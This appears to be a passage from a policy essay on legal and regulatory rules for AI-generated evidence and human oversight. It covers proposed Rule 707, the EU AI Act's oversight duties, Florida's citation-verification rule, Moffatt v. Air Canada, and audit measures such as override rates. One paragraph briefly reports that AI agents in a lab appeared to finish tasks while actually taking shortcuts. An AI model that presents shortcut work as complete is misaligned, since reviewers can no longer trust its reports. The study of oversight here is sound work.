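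| | English presumption | Rule 707, August 2025 | Rule 707, revised May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | Computer evidence in general | Machine output that amounts to expert opinion | AI output that amounts to expert opinion |
| Starting point | The computer was working correctly | The party using the output must show that it is reliable | The party using the output must show that it is reliable |
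| Who needs an expert | In practice, the challenger | Often the party using the output | Ordinarily the party using the output |
| Exemptions | None needed | "Simple scientific instruments" | Facts a court can accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |

The different starting points matter most when evidence is missing. Seema Misra could not get the data she needed to cast doubt on Horizon. Under a rule like 707, the prosecution would have had to show that the software was reliable before the jury saw the shortfall, so missing fault records would have hindered the prosecution instead of her.

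But Rule 707 might not have helped her, because the revised draft covers only AI, which it defines as systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. An accounting program that subtracts one figure from another probably falls outside that definition. In November 2025 the committee had rejected a narrower focus on machine learning, partly to cover other sophisticated computer systems. If the revised draft became law, a language model's opinion would face a stricter test than a ledger like Horizon's.

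The committee also had trouble deciding which machines to exempt. The exemption for simple scientific instruments would have covered thermometers and scales, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bexis (2025) reported that an earlier draft would also have exempted "routinely relied upon commercial software", which some of the committee's advisers considered too broad. Routine use does not show that software is accurate, since Post Office branches relied on the faulty Horizon system every day. The committee also rejected an exemption for machines whose reliability the general public knows, because it did not want public opinion to determine the rule's scope.

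According to the note accompanying the revised draft, a judge should consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether the output can be reproduced. She should also consider whether independent evaluators have tested the system and whether the other side knows enough about how it works. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, she should usually exclude the evidence, although an expert could still justify admitting it with validation studies that show a low error rate.

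This comes close to testing whether deference to the output is earned, because reliability has to be shown for the kind of task at hand. A well-written rationale from the model would do little to meet these tests. If the judge admits the output, the note suggests she consider warning jurors not to assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. The 2025 version of that warning also told them not to assume it was unreliable, but the committee has since dropped those words.

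### Objections and delay

The committee received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many objected that "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, the term covers any computer printout. The National Law Review reports that other critics thought the rule too narrow, because it would apply only when a party admits that a machine produced the evidence. It also reports a worry that a party who can't afford an expert could lose access to useful evidence. The rule could therefore hurt a defendant who wants to use AI to analyse thousands of pages of disclosure, though it could also protect one whom the prosecution accuses based on AI output.

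The sharpest disagreement is about whether the problem exists yet. The Justice Department told the committee that it had not appeared in court and that judges already have the powers they need. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, replied that defenders are already seeing such evidence. She distinguished a tool that copies a phone's contents from an AI tool that infers from those contents who is connected to whom. A copy may need no expert, but an expert would normally draw the inference. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that both civil and criminal litigators have warned that judges are already accepting AI evidence at face value. Neither side offered a count, and both have an interest, since prosecutors would often have to meet the new test and defenders would often benefit from it.

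Bellin instead proposes extending the hearsay rule to statements by AI. The rule generally bars a witness from repeating what another person told her as proof that it is true. Courts would use its existing exceptions to decide which AI statements to admit. The committee thinks the rule fits badly, because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. However, courts exclude hearsay when the speaker isn't there to answer questions, so this could equally be a reason to extend the rule.

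In May 2026 the committee postponed a decision so that it could consult experts in the autumn. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panellists at the October meeting struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from ordinary uses of software. By November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider effort to write AI rules, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that any version of the proposed rule was, at the earliest, more than three years from taking effect.

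Ontario may move faster. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee has sent the attorney general proposals that would require parties to disclose the AI system they used, how it was trained and what prompts they gave it. The prompts could be especially revealing because they would show the other side whether the questions were slanted.

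English courts still presume that a computer was working properly, but this presumption fits language models poorly. A model can invent a court case without malfunctioning, because the same process produces its true and false statements. A court could therefore presume that the model was working properly and still have no reason to believe what it wrote.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

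The EU's AI Act puts many of its duties on the organisations that build and use AI, long before a dispute reaches court. The strictest apply to *high-risk* systems, which include many that public bodies use to assess benefit claims, evaluate evidence in criminal investigations or help judges research the facts and the law. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

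- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations using high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

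Few laws describe overreliance so directly, but awareness is the weakest of these protections. In the experiments described earlier, people who had been warned that AI makes mistakes often still accepted them. The power to override helps only if the official has a reason to use it, and the article sets no minimum time for review. An agency could train its staff, give them an override button and still expect them to review 200 files a day.

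Article 6 of the Act exempts a system on the high-risk list from these duties if it only performs a preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people. An agency might argue that a model which summarises disability files is only preparing them for a caseworker. But a summary can change the caseworker's decision more than that argument implies. The American test of whether output is the "principal basis" for a decision has the same problem.

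These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law. Nobody can say whether Article 14 makes officials better at catching errors, because its duties don't yet bind anyone.

### Duties to verify

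Rules on court filings make the person who signs responsible for checking them. In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require that filings verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. This duty applies whether or not AI produced the citation, so a lawyer can't avoid it by saying that she didn't know a colleague had used AI. The requirement would cover an invented case and probably a false quotation, but a brief that leaves out an unfavourable precedent could still satisfy it.

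Lawyers already had to check their sources, so Florida's change adds an explicit promise to an existing duty. The promise may prompt some of them to look up a case before filing, but it may also become a standard sentence that a language model can write as easily as the rest of the document. The federal courts may not follow Florida. Baker Botts reports that papers prepared for the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules recommended against an AI certificate, on the ground that the existing rule on signing court documents gives judges the tools they need.

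An organisation can be held responsible when its chatbot misleads a member of the public. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, a man asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could apply after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. As Blanchard and colleagues explain, the tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal awarded him roughly C$650 in damages.

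In *Moffatt*, the tribunal saw no reason why the passenger should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. The ruling put the cost of the error on the organisation that chose the system, whereas postmasters' contracts had made them pay for shortfalls they could not explain. In the checking model, that gives the organisation more reason to look for mistakes. But the ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a promise the passenger wanted to enforce. If the chatbot had wrongly told him he was entitled to nothing, he might have believed it and never brought a claim.

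### Less deference on paper

These texts provide the strongest argument against the prediction that fluent AI will get more unearned deference than simple software. English courts presumed that Horizon was working, and the Australian agency made claimants disprove its averages, but none of the rules described in this section treats a language model's fluent output as proof that it is true. The revised Rule 707 would make a party prove that AI output is reliable, and Article 14 explicitly warns reviewers about overreliance. Florida requires someone to vouch for every citation, and an airline could not disclaim responsibility for what its chatbot said.

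The people writing rules for AI have also seen earlier software fail. Horizon reached branches when lawmakers thought most computer errors were easy to spot, whereas public bodies adopted language models after several software scandals and widespread reports of hallucinations. If institutional deference depends mainly on formal rules, fluent AI starts with less of it than simple software did.

This argument has two weaknesses, even without evidence of how the rules work in practice. Rule 707 is still a proposal and Article 14 does not yet apply, so the argument largely compares old rules that courts and agencies enforced with new ones they may never have to enforce. The rules are also strictest when someone presents AI output as AI output. If a caseworker adopts a model's reasons and signs the decision, a tribunal may see those reasons only as hers.

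### What a reviewer's signature adds

Rules that require a human reviewer are meant to limit deference, but they can also make unchecked output look checked. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, argue that adding a person to a process doesn't by itself make the system accountable. They say that for oversight to be effective, the reviewer must know what the system can do, see what it did, have real control over it and be able to step in before a failure does damage. If she has an approval button without these, the oversight is "nominal", and she risks becoming a "moral crumple zone", a person better placed to absorb the blame for a failure than to prevent it.

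The report's evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers test how well AI agents perform ordinary scientific tasks. They examine each agent's output and the record of how it worked. In some cases an agent appeared to have completed a task, but closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. These reviewers were specialists whose job was to look for such failures. A caseworker with 11 minutes per file has far less chance of finding them, although a benefits decision may be simpler to check than a biological analysis. The report does not measure how often reviewers in courts or agencies overrule AI.

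The claim that review legitimises deference assumes in part that reviewers miss errors they are supposed to catch, and the evidence for this is mixed. Two studies support it. In the MIT Solve experiment, written rationales made evaluators less likely to overrule bad advice. In the Anthropic study, specialists repeated an agent's arguments as their own and rarely mentioned the agent. The Dutch experiments with civil servants point somewhat the other way, because officials did not follow an algorithm more than they followed a human expert.

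The other part of the argument is that a human signature makes everyone else less likely to check the output. The Georgia judges and the Birmingham safety panel fit this description, but they were deferring to lawyers and police officers, as they would have done without AI. None of the experiments described so far tested whether an appeal body trusts machine-generated reasons more once an official has signed them.

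Even a poor reviewer catches some errors, so an official's signature leaves claimants worse off only if it discourages enough appeals to outweigh that benefit. In an invented example, a system wrongly refuses 1,000 claims. If the letters say that software made the decision, 20% of claimants appeal and 60% of those win, which leaves 880 errors. If an official signs the letters, claimants are more inclined to accept the decision, and only 10% appeal, with the same success rate. The official must then catch at least 64 of the 1,000 errors to leave claimants as a group no worse off than without her. A careful reviewer would easily catch more than that, but one who approves nearly everything would make matters worse.

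### Override rates, review times and appeals

Agencies could settle much of this by recording what reviewers do. The simplest measure is the *override rate*, the share of the system's recommendations that reviewers reject. A low rate could mean that the system is good or that nobody is checking it, so an auditor also needs the system's error rate. Suppose she re-examines a random sample and estimates that 500 of 10,000 recommendations were wrong. If reviewers overrode only 80, they caught at most 16% of the errors. If 30 of those overrides rejected good advice, reviewers caught 10%.

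Time spent per review can show that a full check was impossible. An official who signs 200 recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour day averages two minutes and 15 seconds on each. If comparing a recommendation with the whole file takes 25 minutes, she can't have done that for more than 18 of them. Longer times are weaker evidence of care, since she may have spent the extra time polishing the letter. Comparing the time she spends on correct recommendations with the time she spends on ones with errors planted to test her would help.

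The success rate of appeals is the hardest of the three to interpret. If most appeals succeed, the original reviews were probably poor, at least in the cases that people appealed. If few succeed, the decisions may have been right, or the appeal body may have trusted the same persuasive reasons that the official did. An auditor could distinguish these two explanations by having someone decide a sample of the files again, including some that nobody appealed, without seeing the model's output. If the new decisions often differed from ones that appeal bodies had upheld, the low success rate would be a sign that those bodies had deferred too.

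Researchers could test the effect of the signature by giving appeal judges the same files and reasons. Some judges would be told that a model wrote the reasons, others that an official had reviewed the model's work, and others would see only the official's name. If judges missed more errors under the official's name, required review would be adding to the output's authority. If they found the same errors regardless of who signed, the main concern would be how many errors reviewers catch.

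Much of this depends on records that agencies may not keep long enough. The AI Act will generally require organisations to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but a claimant whose appeal takes a year could find that the agency has already deleted the log of her case.
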